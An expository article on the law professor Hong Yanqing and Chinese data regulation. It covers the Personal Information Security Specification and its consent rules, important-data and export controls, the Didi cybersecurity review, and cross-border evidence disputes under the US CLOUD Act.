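# Hong Yanqing on Chinese data security law and AI regulation

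## Hong Yanqing and China's personal information standard

Hong Yanqing (洪延青) is a professor of law at Beijing Institute of Technology who works on data protection, cybersecurity and the movement of data across borders. He led the drafting of the Personal Information Security Specification (GB/T 35273, "the Specification"), a national standard that since 2018 has set out in detail how organisations in China should collect, use and share information about people.

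Hong holds a doctorate from Utrecht University in the Netherlands. Before moving to Peking University, he worked at the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the central regulator for internet content, data exports and most AI services. Both facts come from the World Economic Forum's *Hong Yanqing*, an undated page that may be partly out of date. It lists Beijing Institute of Technology as his employer, but repeats almost word for word *Yanqing HONG*, a biography from his time at Peking University on the site of VUB, a university in Brussels. The repeated text includes the line that Hong "now leads" the standards work on personal data.

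Hong was still a senior fellow at Peking University in November 2019, when Hong Kong's privacy commissioner published a guide to mainland law that he had advised on, PCPD's *內地民商事務所涉個人信息及網絡安全主要法規簡介* (2019). The guide uses the past tense for his roles as head of the group that drafted the Specification, a 2016 project, and deputy head of the group for guidelines on assessing data exports, a 2017 project. By May 2023 he was lecturing as a member of Beijing Institute of Technology. The undated biographies also list him as a regular participant in a China–EU expert group on the digital economy and cybersecurity, which the CAC organises with the European Commission's digital department, though that role may have ended.

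Hong often comments on rules that he helped to write. He is therefore a very good source on what the drafters intended, but he has a personal stake in whether they got it right.

### Three laws and a voluntary standard

China has three main statutes on data. The Cybersecurity Law, in force since June 2017, covers the security of networks and critical infrastructure. It also requires network operators to tell people why they collect personal information and to obtain consent. According to the South China Morning Post, the Data Security Law followed in September 2021 and the Personal Information Protection Law in November. The Data Security Law governs all kinds of data from the standpoint of national security, while the Personal Information Protection Law deals with individuals' rights over their own information.

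TC260, the national committee that drafts cybersecurity and data standards, supplies much of the detail that the statutes lack. *内地数据安全和个人信息保护新发展* (Hong, 2023), the slides of a Hong Kong lecture on new developments in mainland data law, describes TC260 as a 100-member body that works under the CAC's guidance. The committee's chair came from the central cyberspace office, and its deputy chairs included officials from the CAC and the ministries for industry and public security.

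The same slides sort the core values of Chinese data policy into three groups: security and protection, development and use, and competition abroad. The statutes Hong quotes combine the first two. Article 1 of the Personal Information Protection Law lists the protection of people's rights and the "reasonable use" of their information among the law's purposes, and the Data Security Law defines data security as effective protection together with lawful use. Competition abroad matters more for Hong's work on foreign access to data than for the Specification.

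Chinese law separates mandatory national standards, marked GB, from recommended ones, marked GB/T. The Specification is a recommended standard, so a company does not break the law merely by departing from it. Its force is indirect, as the IAPP, a professional association for privacy specialists, explained in 2018. Article 41 of the Cybersecurity Law requires consent but does not say what counts as valid consent. The Specification does, so officials can use it to judge a company's consent screen. TC260's draft guidelines on data exports also relied on the Specification's category of sensitive information, so a company could not finish the self-assessment in those guidelines without using the Specification.

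The CAC soon cited the Specification when it ordered the payment service Alipay to correct its data practices, according to a 2018 law-firm note on JD Supra. In *使命与界限* ("Mission and limits"), an essay on the draft rules of 2019, the lawyers Zhu Min and Cai Kemeng called the Specification "soft law" with an influence well beyond its intended status.

### What the Specification requires

The standard has two versions. The first took effect on 1 May 2018 and is available in English as *Translation* (2019) by DigiChina, a Stanford project on Chinese technology policy. The second, the State Administration for Market Regulation's *信息安全技术 个人信息安全规范* (2020), replaced it on 1 October 2020. Hong is listed first among the second version's drafters. The drafting organisations include Tencent, Alibaba, Huawei and a research institute of the Ministry of Public Security.

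The standard defines "personal information" as any recorded information that identifies a particular person, alone or in combination with other information, or that reflects that person's activities. The second half of the definition goes beyond the Cybersecurity Law, which covers only information that identifies someone. "Sensitive" personal information is information whose leak or abuse could endanger a person or their property, or could easily damage their reputation or health or expose them to discrimination. Examples include fingerprints, bank accounts, transaction records, hotel stays and records of a person's movements.

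For ordinary information, the 2020 version accepts "authorised consent", which may be passive. A person who knows that data is being collected in an area and does not leave counts as having agreed. For sensitive information, an organisation needs "explicit consent", which is a statement or a deliberate act such as ticking a box. Both versions also list eleven situations in which an organisation needs no consent, including national security, criminal investigation, information that people have published themselves, performing a contract that the person asked for, and repairing faults in a product.

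The drafters began revising the standard about six months after it took effect, to close what DigiChina calls loopholes. The drafters thought these let companies collect too much personal information.

- **Bundling.** The 2017 version already separated core functions from additional ones, though only for sensitive information. A draft of January 2019 proposed different levels of consent for "basic" and "additional" functions generally. The main clause of the final text works function by function: a company may not make users accept every function at once, and refusal of one function may not degrade the others.
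- **Personalised display.** A company must mark personalised content clearly. Online shops must also offer search results that ignore the user's traits, and news services must provide a simple way to turn personalisation off.
- **Third-party access.** A company that builds another firm's data-collecting product into its own must label it, set security duties by contract, supervise the supplier and cut off access if necessary.

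To see how these rules fit together, suppose a food-delivery app asks for users' location, carries a news feed, and uses a map from an outside supplier.

1. If the phone works out its position and sends nothing back to the developer, the developer has not "collected" anything. The 2020 text gives offline navigation software as its example.
2. Once location data leave the phone they are personal information, and a record of movements is sensitive. The user must actively agree, knowing the purpose.
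3. The developer may collect only what the function cannot work without, and no more often than the function needs. Finding the customer's street passes that test. Tailoring the news feed almost certainly fails it.
4. If the user refuses, the developer may withhold the function that depends on location. The news feed must go on working as before, and the app may not keep asking. Wanting to "improve the service" does not justify forcing the user to agree.
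5. A list of restaurants near an address that the user has chosen, in the same order for everybody, is not personalised. A list that reflects past orders is, and the user must then have an impersonal alternative.
6. If the map supplier's code gathers location without asking the user itself, the developer is a joint controller for that collection and shares responsibility for it.

Much of an app's privacy, however, is outside its developer's control. In the 2023 slides, Hong traces an ordinary app's privacy problems to three sources: the way the phone's operating system groups and grants permissions, the app's design, and the servers that store and share the data. By then, TC260 was drafting separate standards for phone makers and app stores.

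### The argument over strictness

The Specification appeared as the European Union was preparing to apply its General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). Samm Sacks of the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, wrote in early 2018 that the Chinese text was in places more onerous than the GDPR. CSIS's *New China Data Privacy Standard Looks More Far-Reaching than GDPR* gave four reasons: a broader category of sensitive information, stricter requirements for privacy notices, more security testing, and the lack of any counterpart to "legitimate interests". The GDPR's legitimate interests ground lets a company process data without consent for its own justified purposes, unless the individual's rights outweigh them.

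Hong replied in a Chinese post titled "Is the Personal Information Security Specification Really Stricter than the EU and the US?" (个人信息安全规范真的比欧盟和美国更严格吗). Sacks then described his reply, quoting it in English, in CSIS's *China's Emerging Data Privacy System and GDPR*, and largely accepted that the drafters had meant to be more permissive than the GDPR.

Hong's main point was that the standard's consent requirements were "looser than the EU and more in line with the United States" because silence could sometimes count as consent. The drafting history supports him, since the draft released for public comment required explicit consent everywhere and the final version kept the word "explicit" only in some places. But Hong conceded that the text never mentioned implied consent, and Sacks warned that enforcement officials could interpret it differently. The 2020 version settled the question in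 Hong's favour by defining passive consent.

Hong said the drafters of the standard could not add legitimate interests as a ground for collecting personal information, because the Cybersecurity Law made consent the only ground and the drafters of a standard "are not legislators". They instead tried to fit the substance of legitimate interests into the list of exceptions, which Hong compared to "dancing with shackles". He added that companies might even be better off this way, since a European company that relies on legitimate interests has to justify doing so and bears the risk of being wrong.

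This explains the drafting well, but it should reassure companies less than Hong suggests. If the statute permits collection only with consent, a voluntary standard cannot create exceptions, and any official could apply the statute against a company that relies on one. Sacks made this objection and expected selective enforcement. Hong's other assurance, that the Specification is a guideline and perhaps not the only way to comply, has a similar weakness, because a company that chooses another way has to persuade officials who judge compliance by the Specification.

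Of the remaining criticisms, the one that sensitive information is defined too broadly seems right. The IAPP found that the 2017 annex included even personal phone numbers, and the passages that Sacks quotes do not address the issue. The complaint that companies must deliver privacy notices to users one by one is weaker, since the same clause allows a public announcement where individual delivery would cost too much. Some of the exceptions are also wider than Europe's, and the JD Supra note cites those for fault repair and news reporting.

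"Stricter than the GDPR" was a poor description of the consent rules in 2018 but a fair one of the scope of sensitive data. Hong defended the Specification by arguing that it required less of companies than its critics feared, which is more reassuring to companies than to their users.

### Companies and the state

Other critics focus less on the comparison with Europe than on who must follow the rules. *New rules strengthen data privacy in China* (2018) predicted that the new framework would protect citizens from companies misusing their data but not from government surveillance. *Creating a state-led market*, from the EU's security-studies institute (EUISS), contrasts the late arrival of privacy rules in 2018 with a digital policing programme that began in 1998 and a police data platform that became notorious for its role in Xinjiang.

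The Specification's wording supports the critics. It applies to all kinds of organisations, so a public body can in principle be a controller. But an organisation doesn't need consent to collect or share information if the purpose relates directly to national security, public safety or a criminal investigation. It may also refuse a person's request to see or delete the data on the same grounds. The Specification provides no outside check on these exceptions. The GDPR also excludes police work, but a separate EU directive covers it.

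Early enforcement of the Cybersecurity Law also pushed companies to collect personal information. CSIS reported penalties for companies that had failed to make users register under their real names, so a company could get into trouble for collecting too little information about its users as well as too much. Hong does not address this objection in the passages that Sacks quotes or in the 2023 slides.

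### After the 2021 law

The Personal Information Protection Law lifted the restrictions that Hong had complained of. Consent is still the general rule, but the statute itself now allows processing without it for contracts, staff management, legal duties and some other purposes. It has no general ground of legitimate interests. The law also ruled out much of what Hong had defended in 2018, because Article 14 requires consent to be voluntary, informed and explicit, which leaves little room for treating silence as consent. Article 29 requires separate consent for sensitive information. Fines can reach 50 million yuan or 5% of annual turnover, whereas the Cybersecurity Law of 2017 capped them at one million yuan or ten times the unlawful gains.

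The category of sensitive information changed too. The statute defines it by harm to dignity or to the safety of persons and property, and a separate standard based on that definition took effect in November 2025. The categories listed in Morgan Lewis' *China's New Standard on Sensitive Personal Information Goes into Effect November 1* (2025) still include location and tracking data. They omit transaction records and hotel stays, which the 2020 Specification names, but retain a catch-all for other high-risk information.

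TC260 is revising the Specification. It released a new draft on 17 June 2026 and took comments until 16 August. The revised standard would remain voluntary and would gain a chapter on choosing the right legal basis, with worked scenarios (Li and Zhou, 2026, *China proposes significant amendments to the National Standard on Personal Information Protection*).

The drafters have narrowed the contract exception over time. In 2018 Sacks thought that it might stretch to merely signing up for a service. The 2020 version added a note that a privacy policy should not count as a contract. Kenneth Zhou of the law firm JunHe writes for Conventus Law (2026) that under the 2026 draft, the contract ground would cover only what the core purpose of the contract requires, and personalised advertising would need its own consent. Hong's description of the standard as business-friendly fits the first version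 much better than the 2026 draft.

Meanwhile, the CAC is moving some of the same rules into binding law. In August 2026 it was consulting on regulations for large handlers of personal information, with 10 million people's data as one of the criteria. 人民邮电报's *个人信息保护分层治理体系迎来制度完善* (2026), a report in a telecommunications newspaper, lists duties including minimum collection, an easy way to turn off personalised recommendations and an itemised list of third-party code. Companies would also need a supervisory committee of at least seven people, two-thirds of them outsiders. In that report, Pan Helin, an economist who advises the industry ministry, illustrated the minimum-collection rule with a photo editor, which needs access to the user's album but not their location.

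## Important data, data exports and the Didi review

The Specification sets out an organisation's duties to the people whose information it holds, while the Data Security Law addresses risks to the country and so covers maps, factory output and traffic counts as well as personal information. Under Article 21, the state grades data by their importance to the economy and society and by the harm that leaking, altering or misusing them would cause.

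The law names two grades. Core data bear on national security, the lifelines of the economy, important areas of people's livelihood or major public interests. The legislature added this grade only in the final text, as the lawyers Duan, Cai and Hu noted in *开启数据安全治理新篇章* (2021). Important data rank below core data, and the law does not define them. Hong's lecture slides *数据出境安全评估:背景和要点* (September 2022) describe important data as electronic data whose alteration, destruction, leak or illegal use could endanger national security or the public interest. All other data are "general data", a label the CAC used in draft regulations of November 2021, according to Huanqiu's *国家网信办:拟建立数据分类分级保护制度* (2021).

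A national coordination body works with the ministries on a catalogue of important data. Each region and sector regulator then writes a more detailed catalogue for its own area or sector, according to DigiChina's translation of the law. Transport officials therefore decide which ride-hailing data counts as important, and health officials do the same for hospital data. The CAC coordinates the rules for online data.

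An organisation that holds important data must put a named person and a management body in charge of their security. It must also assess the risks regularly and report to its regulator. The State Council's *网络数据安全管理条例* (2024), regulations on network data in force since January 2025, made the report annual and required a further assessment before an organisation passes important data to another. Stricter rules apply to core data, with fines of up to 10 million yuan.

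### How harmless records become sensitive

A row in a ride-hailing company's trip log holds a pick-up point, a drop-off point, two times and an account number. It is sensitive for the passenger but almost useless to a foreign intelligence service.

Someone with a year of trip records for a whole city could select every trip that ends within 200 metres of an unmarked compound. Counting those trips by hour gives the shift pattern. Accounts that recur probably belong to staff, and the other ends of their trips show where they live. A sudden rise in arrivals at night suggests that something unusual is happening inside. Deleting the passengers' names would not help much, because the sensitive information is about the site.

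Something like this happened with the fitness app Strava, which released a map of 27 million users' exercise routes in November 2017. Many American soldiers used the app, and in January 2018 analysts noticed that the map revealed the locations of US bases in Afghanistan.

Regulators have begun to address this problem in Beijing's lists of restricted data exports for its free-trade zone. The first edition, the Beijing government's *数据出境管理清单(负面清单)(2024版)* (2024), treated traffic and location data about military zones, defence firms and government offices as important data. The 2025 edition added data from which someone could identify such places "after aggregation and analysis", which clearly covers the trip log.

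The Strava case comes from Liu Jinrui, a researcher at the China Law Society who argued, while the law was still a draft, for building the whole regime around important data. Liu wrote in *数据安全范式革新及其立法展开* (2021) that older security law protects data against theft, tampering and loss. Those protections don't address the danger of the trip log, which comes from analysing data that the analyst may hold lawfully. Liu reasoned that dangerous conclusions generally require sensitive inputs, so the state can remove most of the risk by keeping those inputs in authorised hands, and can leave other data alone.

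Under the proposals that followed, companies would declare their important data, the sector regulator would confirm the declaration, and a company could appeal. A collection of personal information would count as important data only if it was both large and of a risky kind, such as health records or data on people in security posts. Liu objected to a 2017 draft that used size alone, with cut-offs of 500,000 people or 1,000 gigabytes. Important data would stay in China unless the regulator gave specific permission.

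The argument is weakest on sensitive inputs. Jogging routes were not sensitive until Strava combined them, and Liu accepts that trivial data can become high-risk in bulk. A catalogue that officials write in advance will either miss some of these combinations or grow so long that it no longer leaves other data alone.

Hong's 2022 slides draw the boundary differently, excluding personal information from important data, though statistics and other products derived from large amounts of it may qualify. On this reading, the trip log remains personal information, while a heat map made from it could be important data. This distinction is awkward because anyone who has the log can make the map. Beijing's list avoids this problem by naming vehicle coordinates and tracks themselves. *China Law Update* (2024) in the Tsinghua China Law Review cites Hong's journal article on grading data "from the perspective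 of national security" (国家安全视野中的数据分类分级保护). The article's title suggests the same starting point as Liu's.

### A category that is hard to apply

The most common complaint about important data is that companies cannot tell whether they have any. Hong's slides from September 2022, the month the export rules took effect, describe the exact scope as "not yet clear" and give examples instead, such as reserves of strategic materials. Zhang Min and colleagues (2022), in *数据分类分级及其发展路径研究*, likewise found inconsistent standards and no clear way to identify important or core data. Ding (2024) still called for clear and uniform categories in *The Making of Data Security Law in China*.

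TC260 had trouble producing a guide to identifying important data. It began work on a separate standard in April 2021 and went through three drafts between January and May 2022, according to the Japanese trade-control body CISTEC in *重要データ識別ガイドラインについて* (2024). Linklaters' *Key drafter reveals internal re-cut of Guideline for Identification of Critical Data* recounts that one internal version came out only because a drafter shared it with followers on WeChat. TC260 never published the separate standard. Its content became an annex to GB/T 43697, a general standard on grading data that took effect in October 2024.

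The annex gives general criteria, so the sector catalogues still have to be written. In November 2024 the accountancy firm KPMG described the identification of important data as work in progress (KPMG's *数据安全:护航数字经济高质量发展*). The complaint therefore seems right, at least for industries without a published list. Some vagueness is unavoidable when the harm depends on what other data an adversary holds, but that is a reason for regulators to decide what counts as important data, and in 2022 they mostly left that decision to companies.

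### Sending data abroad

Vagueness causes companies the most trouble when they want to move data out of China. Hong, who helped lead the drafting of guidelines on export assessments, defends export controls but presents them as limited. According to the 2022 slides, no country requires all electronic data to stay at home, and most require this only for certain kinds, such as health records in Australia or map data in South Korea. However, China defines exports broadly. If an engineer in Singapore opens a non-public database in Shanghai, the company has exported the data, even though the files never moved.

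Hong's 2023 slides give these reasons for control:

- the recipient may protect the data less well than the sender did;
- a different country's law applies once the data have left;
- Chinese regulators have no jurisdiction over the recipient;
- individuals will find it hard to defend their rights abroad;
- the transfer may endanger national security.

Most of the list would be familiar to a European privacy lawyer. The exception is national security, which is why China needs a state review as well as contracts between companies.

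Personal information can leave China by three routes. The CAC may approve the transfer in an outbound security assessment, the sender may sign the CAC's standard contract with the recipient, or a specialist body may certify the parties' data protection. Important data can leave only through the assessment. In Caixin Global's (2021) summary, a transfer needed an assessment if the data was important or if its holder was important, such as an operator of critical infrastructure. The 2022 rules added a third kind of trigger, the number of people whose data was involved.

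A company must do its own assessment of the transfer before applying to the CAC. Hong compared this assessment with the CAC's line by line and found them "highly consistent". Both cover the purpose and necessity of the transfer, the amount and sensitivity of the data, the risk of leaks and the terms of the contract. Only the company has to examine whether the recipient can keep its promises. The CAC also checks whether the sender has obeyed Chinese law, and evaluates the data laws and network security of the recipient's country and whether the recipient's protection meets Chinese requirements.

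A company can therefore do everything in its power and still fail because of where its partner is. In his 2022 slides, Hong advises companies to consider the political and legal environment anyway, and mentions the dispute between China and the United States over the audit papers of listed Chinese companies as a possible obstacle. He also recommends that contracts take effect only once the CAC approves the transfer, or allow termination if it refuses, because otherwise a refusal may put the sender in breach.

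### The 2024 relaxation

On 22 March 2024 the CAC issued new provisions that lifted much of this burden. In *春和景明,波澜不惊*, the lawyers Duan, Hu, Jin and colleagues (2024) expected the greatest relief for companies that have a strong need to send data abroad or send it only for internal management. The main changes were as follows.

| | Rules of 2022 | Since March 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Important data | Assessment | Assessment, but only if a regulator has notified the company or published the category |
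| Holding data on over 1 million people | Assessment for any export of personal information | No longer a trigger in itself |
| Exporting ordinary personal information | Assessment from 100,000 people | Free below 100,000 people; contract or certification up to 1 million; assessment above that |
| Exporting sensitive personal information | Assessment from 10,000 people | Contract or certification below 10,000 people; assessment above that |
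| Counting period | From 1 January of the previous year | From 1 January of the current year |
| Validity of an approval | Two years | Three years |

Some transfers of personal information are now exempt regardless of size, including those needed to book a foreign hotel, deliver a cross-border purchase or manage a company's own staff. Operators of critical infrastructure can use these exemptions too, but otherwise need an assessment for any personal information they export.

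The change for important data addresses the complaint about vagueness better than a definition could have. A company must still try to identify and declare important data, but it no longer has to guess, at its own risk, whether a transfer needs approval because it includes important data.

Free-trade zones may publish "negative lists". Companies in a zone need an assessment, a contract or certification to export data on its list, but can export other data without any of these. Beijing's *数据出境负面清单管理办法(试行)* (2024) provides for lists sector by sector, and Jiangsu's rules of August 2025 and Guangdong's provincial rules follow a similar model. The lists make the law more predictable only for companies inside the zones, and the same data may need approval in one city but not in another.

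In *数据跨境双轨制下个人信息出境监管豁免制度的适用与完善* (2024), Liu argues that the exemptions should lift only the controls that protect individuals, and that a collection amounting to important data should still be restricted. For example, a hotel chain may send each guest's reservation abroad freely because the contract requires it, but the chain's complete bookings could reveal the travel of thousands of officials. Liu's reading protects against that but brings back some of the uncertainty that the exemptions were meant to remove.

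Other scholars think the rules remain too strict. Ye Chuanxing and Yan Wenguang, in *论中国数据跨境制度的现状、问题与纾困路径*, argue that an excessive emphasis on security leaves companies with high costs. Zhang, Liu and Liu (2025), in *行业性数据跨境流动治理*, find that regulators tend to treat everything as a security matter and to regulate very different industries alike. Xu Wanxiu and Zuo Xiaodong (2025), in *全球竞争格局下的中国特色数据跨境流动治理方案研究*, instead describe the Chinese model as a balance of security and development reached by repeated adjustment. The 2024 changes support Xu and Zuo's view that China is willing to adjust its rules, but they also suggest that the critics were right about the 2022 thresholds, which the CAC abandoned after about eighteen months.

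Hong calls the process a "rebalancing" (再平衡) in the title of another article that *China Law Update* cites. The subtitle places it in the context of states' strategies for competing over data, which fits the third policy aim in the 2023 slides, competition abroad.

China has not relaxed its data rules in every field. The Atlantic Council's *Balancing openess and control* (2026) finds that genomic and other strategically sensitive health data are still tightly controlled, and calls uncertainty a defining feature of the Chinese system, especially for large firms. Song Yanmin's *生成式人工智能数据跨境流动的法律风险与规制路径* (2026) considers the export rules for generative AI data still incomplete.

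### The cybersecurity review and Didi

The outbound assessment covers a particular transfer, but the state can also examine a company's conduct through the cybersecurity review. That review began as a check on purchasing. The Cybersecurity Review Measures of April 2020 required operators of critical infrastructure to seek a review before buying network products or services that might affect national security.

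Liu's 2021 article proposed extending this review to the handling of important data instead of relying on foreign investment screening, as the United States had begun to do for businesses with data on more than a million people. Liu thought such screening was opaque and could be abused as a trade barrier, and hoped that a cybersecurity review could be based on technical standards that outsiders could verify.

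The Cybersecurity Review Office, part of the CAC, runs the procedure. A review normally takes up to 45 working days, with 15 more in complicated cases, according to Zuo Xiaodong, then vice-president of the China Information Security Research Institute, quoted by Momentum Works. If the agencies involved disagree, a longer special procedure follows.

Didi, China's largest ride-hailing company, listed in New York on 30 June 2021. On 2 July the office announced a review of the company "to guard against national data security risks" (DigiChina translation). The Star's *Didi cybersecurity review expected to set precedent for future 'national security' probes* (2021) reported that this was the first time Beijing had invoked national security in an investigation of a big technology company, and that Didi's shares fell 5%. Didi had to stop registering new users, and regulators ordered app stores to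 remove its app. The office also opened reviews of the freight platform Full Truck Alliance and the recruitment company Kanzhun, and stopped their registrations too (China Daily). On 16 July the CAC and six other departments began a joint review of Didi. The law firm HFG called a review on this scale very rare.

The review's legal basis was weak, because the Measures then in force were about purchases and the announcement named none. CMS's *China launches cybersecurity review on Didi* (2021) pointed to the broad aims of the National Security Law and to the nature of Didi's business as a network operator. Zuo said the main worry was the leak of confidential data and citizens' personal information. Hu Ying, who headed data security at a research institute under the industry ministry, wrote in an article that the CAC republished that the danger was American access to sensitive data through Chinese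 companies listed in the United States (South China Morning Post).

On 21 July 2022, more than a year after the review began, the CAC announced that it had fined Didi 8.026 billion yuan (about 1.2 billion US dollars) and its chief executive and president one million yuan each. Bird & Bird's *Cybersecurity China* lists the findings on personal information. Didi had collected too much precise location data and too much information about passengers' faces, ages, jobs and families. It had also stored drivers' identity numbers without masking them and analysed passengers' travel intentions without clearly telling them.

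These are privacy offences, and the principle of minimum collection in Hong's Specification covers most of them. The CAC added that Didi's data processing had seriously affected national security, but withheld the details on security grounds. Outsiders can therefore assess the privacy offences but not the threat to national security, which was the stated reason for the review. Liu got the wider review that the 2021 article had asked for, but the CAC did not provide the transparency that was supposed to justify it.

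The CAC changed the rules while the case was still open. It published a draft revision of the Measures on 10 July 2021, eight days after announcing the Didi review (China Briefing's *China Removes Didi from App Stores* (2021)), and the final version took effect on 15 February 2022. An online platform with personal information on more than one million users must now apply for a review before it lists abroad, and the reviewers consider whether a foreign government could influence, control or misuse its data after the listing. One million users is a low threshold in China, so the rule covers almost any consumer platform large enough to interest foreign investors. A Hong Kong listing does not automatically require a review, which gives these companies a reason to prefer Hong Kong to New York.

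Hong's slides of September 2022 and May 2023 do not mention Didi. The English set, *Introduction to Regulations and Enforcement on Data Security and Privacy in China* (Hong, 2023), lists the Measures under purchasing for critical infrastructure and cites the April 2020 version, although the rule on foreign listings had by then been in force for fifteen months.

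## Foreign access to data, the CLOUD Act and TikTok

China's rule on foreign listings reflects a worry that a foreign government could use its power over a company to get the company's data. Police and prosecutors in many countries already use that power when they order a company within their jurisdiction to retrieve evidence from a server abroad. In *“法律战”旋涡中的执法跨境调取数据*, published in the Chinese journal Global Law Review, Hong (2021) compared how the United States, the European Union and China handle such orders.

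According to the article, a government wants both to "take" (取) evidence stored abroad for its own cases and to "guard" (防) data at home against foreign investigators. These aims conflict because other governments can copy any method of taking evidence that one government claims for itself.

### Why investigators bypass the treaties

The traditional way to get evidence from abroad is mutual legal assistance, in which one state asks another for help and the other decides whether to give it. This respects sovereignty but is very slow. Liu Tianjiao (2020), in *数据主权与长臂管辖的理论分野与实践冲突*, describes how a foreign police force requests emails that Google holds in the United States. The local police send the request to their country's central authority, which forwards it to the US Justice Department. A prosecutor there applies to a court for a warrant, and only then can officers ask Google for the data.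 Hong cites research by the American scholars Peter Swire and Justin Hemmings, who put the average wait for a request to the United States at ten months.

Encryption made the delay matter more. Police who intercept a message in transit now get only scrambled data, so they have to get the readable text from the server or the phone, and the server is often abroad. A purely local crime can therefore require foreign help just because the suspects used a foreign app.

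Some governments lost patience. In Brazil, for example, police arrested a Facebook executive after WhatsApp refused to supply messages in a drug case, although Facebook argued that WhatsApp operated separately and had no staff in the country. Hong thinks police use such methods because they have a real need for the evidence, not simply out of contempt for other countries' sovereignty.

### The American, European and Chinese models

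The American model grew out of a dispute with Microsoft. In December 2013 a New York court issued a warrant for a Microsoft user's emails in a drug case. Microsoft refused to hand over the emails, which were stored in Ireland. It argued for what Hong calls the storage-location standard, under which the country where data are stored has authority over them. The government argued for the data-controller standard, which lets a country with authority over a company demand any data the company controls.

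Hong sees serious faults in both standards. Under the storage-location standard, evidence can be out of reach because criminals put it there or because of a company's choice of data centre. The data-controller standard overrides the authority of the country where the data are stored, and leaves companies facing conflicting demands from two legal systems. It also gives other countries a reason to insist on local storage.

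An appeals court sided with Microsoft in 2016. In March 2018, before the Supreme Court could rule, Congress settled the matter by passing the CLOUD Act, which adopted the data-controller standard. The Act also covers foreign companies that have enough contact with the United States. A 1986 law had barred US providers from giving the contents of messages to foreign governments. The CLOUD Act lets "qualifying" governments request them directly from providers. To qualify, a government must meet American standards on privacy and civil liberties and give the United States similar access.

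Hong concludes that the United States has turned its companies into an extension of its territory, so that American data sovereignty reaches as far as they do. This describes the effect well, but it makes the CLOUD Act sound like more of a break than it was. By Hong's own account, US courts had been ordering companies to produce documents from abroad since at least the 1960s.

The EU has fewer global internet companies, so it relies on its market. When Belgian investigators asked Yahoo to identify users, Yahoo replied that it was an American company with no office in Belgium. Belgium's highest court held that Yahoo had to comply because it actively sought Belgian customers. The court added that Belgium was not acting abroad, since Yahoo would bring the data into Belgium before handing it over. In the Google Spain case, the EU's Court of Justice held that EU law applied to Google's American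 search business because a Spanish subsidiary sold its advertising. The GDPR turned both grounds for jurisdiction into general rules. In April 2018, less than a month after the CLOUD Act, the European Commission proposed letting investigators demand electronic evidence from any provider serving the EU, wherever the data was stored.

The EU takes a more traditional approach to protecting data from foreign authorities. In a brief to the US Supreme Court in the Microsoft case, it argued that foreign orders for personal data in Europe should normally go through mutual legal assistance, with narrow exceptions. The EU thus bases its own demands for data on its market but its protection of data on its territory, which is convenient but hard to defend as a principle.

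China relies on territory for both. It refuses to join the Budapest Convention on cybercrime, partly because Article 32 lets investigators collect some data in another country directly over the internet. Hong points out that Chinese police had been doing something very similar under rules from 2014 and 2016, contrary to the position of China's diplomats. He reads later police rules as ending the practice because they don't mention data abroad. That is plausible, but the rules don't explicitly prohibit it.

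China protects data stored in the country with blocking rules, which forbid people to give data or evidence to foreign authorities without official approval. The best-known model is a 1980 French law, passed to obstruct an American antitrust investigation of French shipping companies. China adopted such a rule for criminal cases in 2018 and put broader ones in Article 36 of the Data Security Law and Article 41 of the Personal Information Protection Law.

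### Hong's case against defence alone

Hong accepts that China should resist interference, but doubts that blocking rules alone serve its interests, partly because they put all the pressure on the officials who must approve or refuse each request. China could instead try to ensure that foreign companies never control data in China. Microsoft and Amazon already offer cloud services there only by supplying technology to Chinese partners. Hong says people regard this arrangement as effective protection against the CLOUD Act. But extending it to other industries would contradict China's policy of opening its markets and invite charges of protectionism.

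Hong also expects the expanding powers to make deals with each other, since each has something to trade. Britain had already signed an agreement under the CLOUD Act, and Australia was negotiating one. If the EU followed, China would have no part in writing the rules and would face much greater pressure to accept them.

The conflict would hurt Chinese companies operating abroad. Their safest course is to store data locally and split their products, as ByteDance did with its video apps, Douyin for China and TikTok for everyone else. Tencent did the same with the two versions of WeChat. But a company that splits its product cannot run one global system or use data from all its users to improve it. American and European rivals could avoid this disadvantage if their governments reached an agreement.

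Hong mostly proposes cooperation. China should seek a multilateral solution, but since a global one is unlikely soon, it should start with smaller agreements, for instance with Belt and Road countries, and speed up assistance under its existing legal-assistance treaties. China's domestic blocking rules need clear procedures, deadlines and penalties, and should specify how they relate to the security assessment for data exports. Officials should keep to the principle but apply it flexibly to avoid harming Chinese companies overseas.

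Hong's position rests on a wider definition of data sovereignty, which includes both a state's authority over data within its jurisdiction and the capacity of the country and its companies to hold and use data worldwide. He argues that American power over data depends on American companies operating around the world, so China should judge its evidence rules partly by whether they help Chinese companies expand.

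### An American order for data in Beijing

To see how far the cloud partnerships protect data, suppose US prosecutors want the emails of a suspect who uses an American cloud service in Beijing. The American company supplies the software, and a Chinese partner runs the servers and signs the customer contracts.

1. The prosecutors serve a warrant on the American company. A US court has jurisdiction over it, and under the CLOUD Act the location of the servers makes no difference.
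2. The company has to comply only if it possesses, keeps or controls the emails. It answers that the partner does all of this. Wang Xue (2025), in *数据控制者取证模式的实践抵牾、理论反思及应对策略*, explains that US courts use two tests of control, a legal right to obtain the data and a practical ability to do so, and that several appeals courts combine them.
3. If only the partner can open the accounts, the order should fail. If American engineers can log in remotely to repair the system, a court may find that the company has control, whatever the contract says.
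4. The prosecutors could pursue the partner instead, but only if it has enough contact with the United States. A New York court found such contact in the case of Bank of China and ordered its Beijing head office to produce records.
5. If a US court does find control, Article 36 still forbids anyone in China to hand over the emails without approval. The CLOUD Act's own procedure for objecting on grounds of foreign law is no help, because it protects only the laws of qualifying governments, and China is not one. The company can still ask the court to weigh Chinese law as a matter of comity, or respect for other states' laws.

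The partnership is therefore a defence only if the American company has actually given up access. That depends on who holds the passwords and encryption keys, which a regulator would have to check.

### How much a blocking rule is worth

The appeal to comity usually fails. In a 2019 case that Wang describes, Chinese banks told a US court in Washington that they would break Chinese law by producing records. The court called their fear of punishment speculative because they could not name any bank that China had punished for doing so. An objection based on Swiss bank secrecy succeeded in New York, where a judge blocked a subpoena for Swiss documents after learning that Switzerland had jailed a former bank employee for helping German tax officials. Wang cites a finding that US courts explicitly consider a blocking rule's enforcement history in 63% of such conflicts.

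Some courts avoid the conflict altogether. In 2022 a California judge read the Personal Information Protection Law's exception for legal duties as covering duties under American court orders, so Chinese law no longer prevented compliance. Chinese objections sometimes succeed. In another California case that year, the court refused to make a defendant hand over electronic devices.

Wang agrees with Hong that defence alone works badly, but takes a tougher position, arguing that China should enforce its blocking rules, support companies that suffer abroad for obeying them, and retaliate against countries that collect data unilaterally. Wang also proposes exemptions for companies with close ties to the requesting country, if the data are unrelated to business or people in China.

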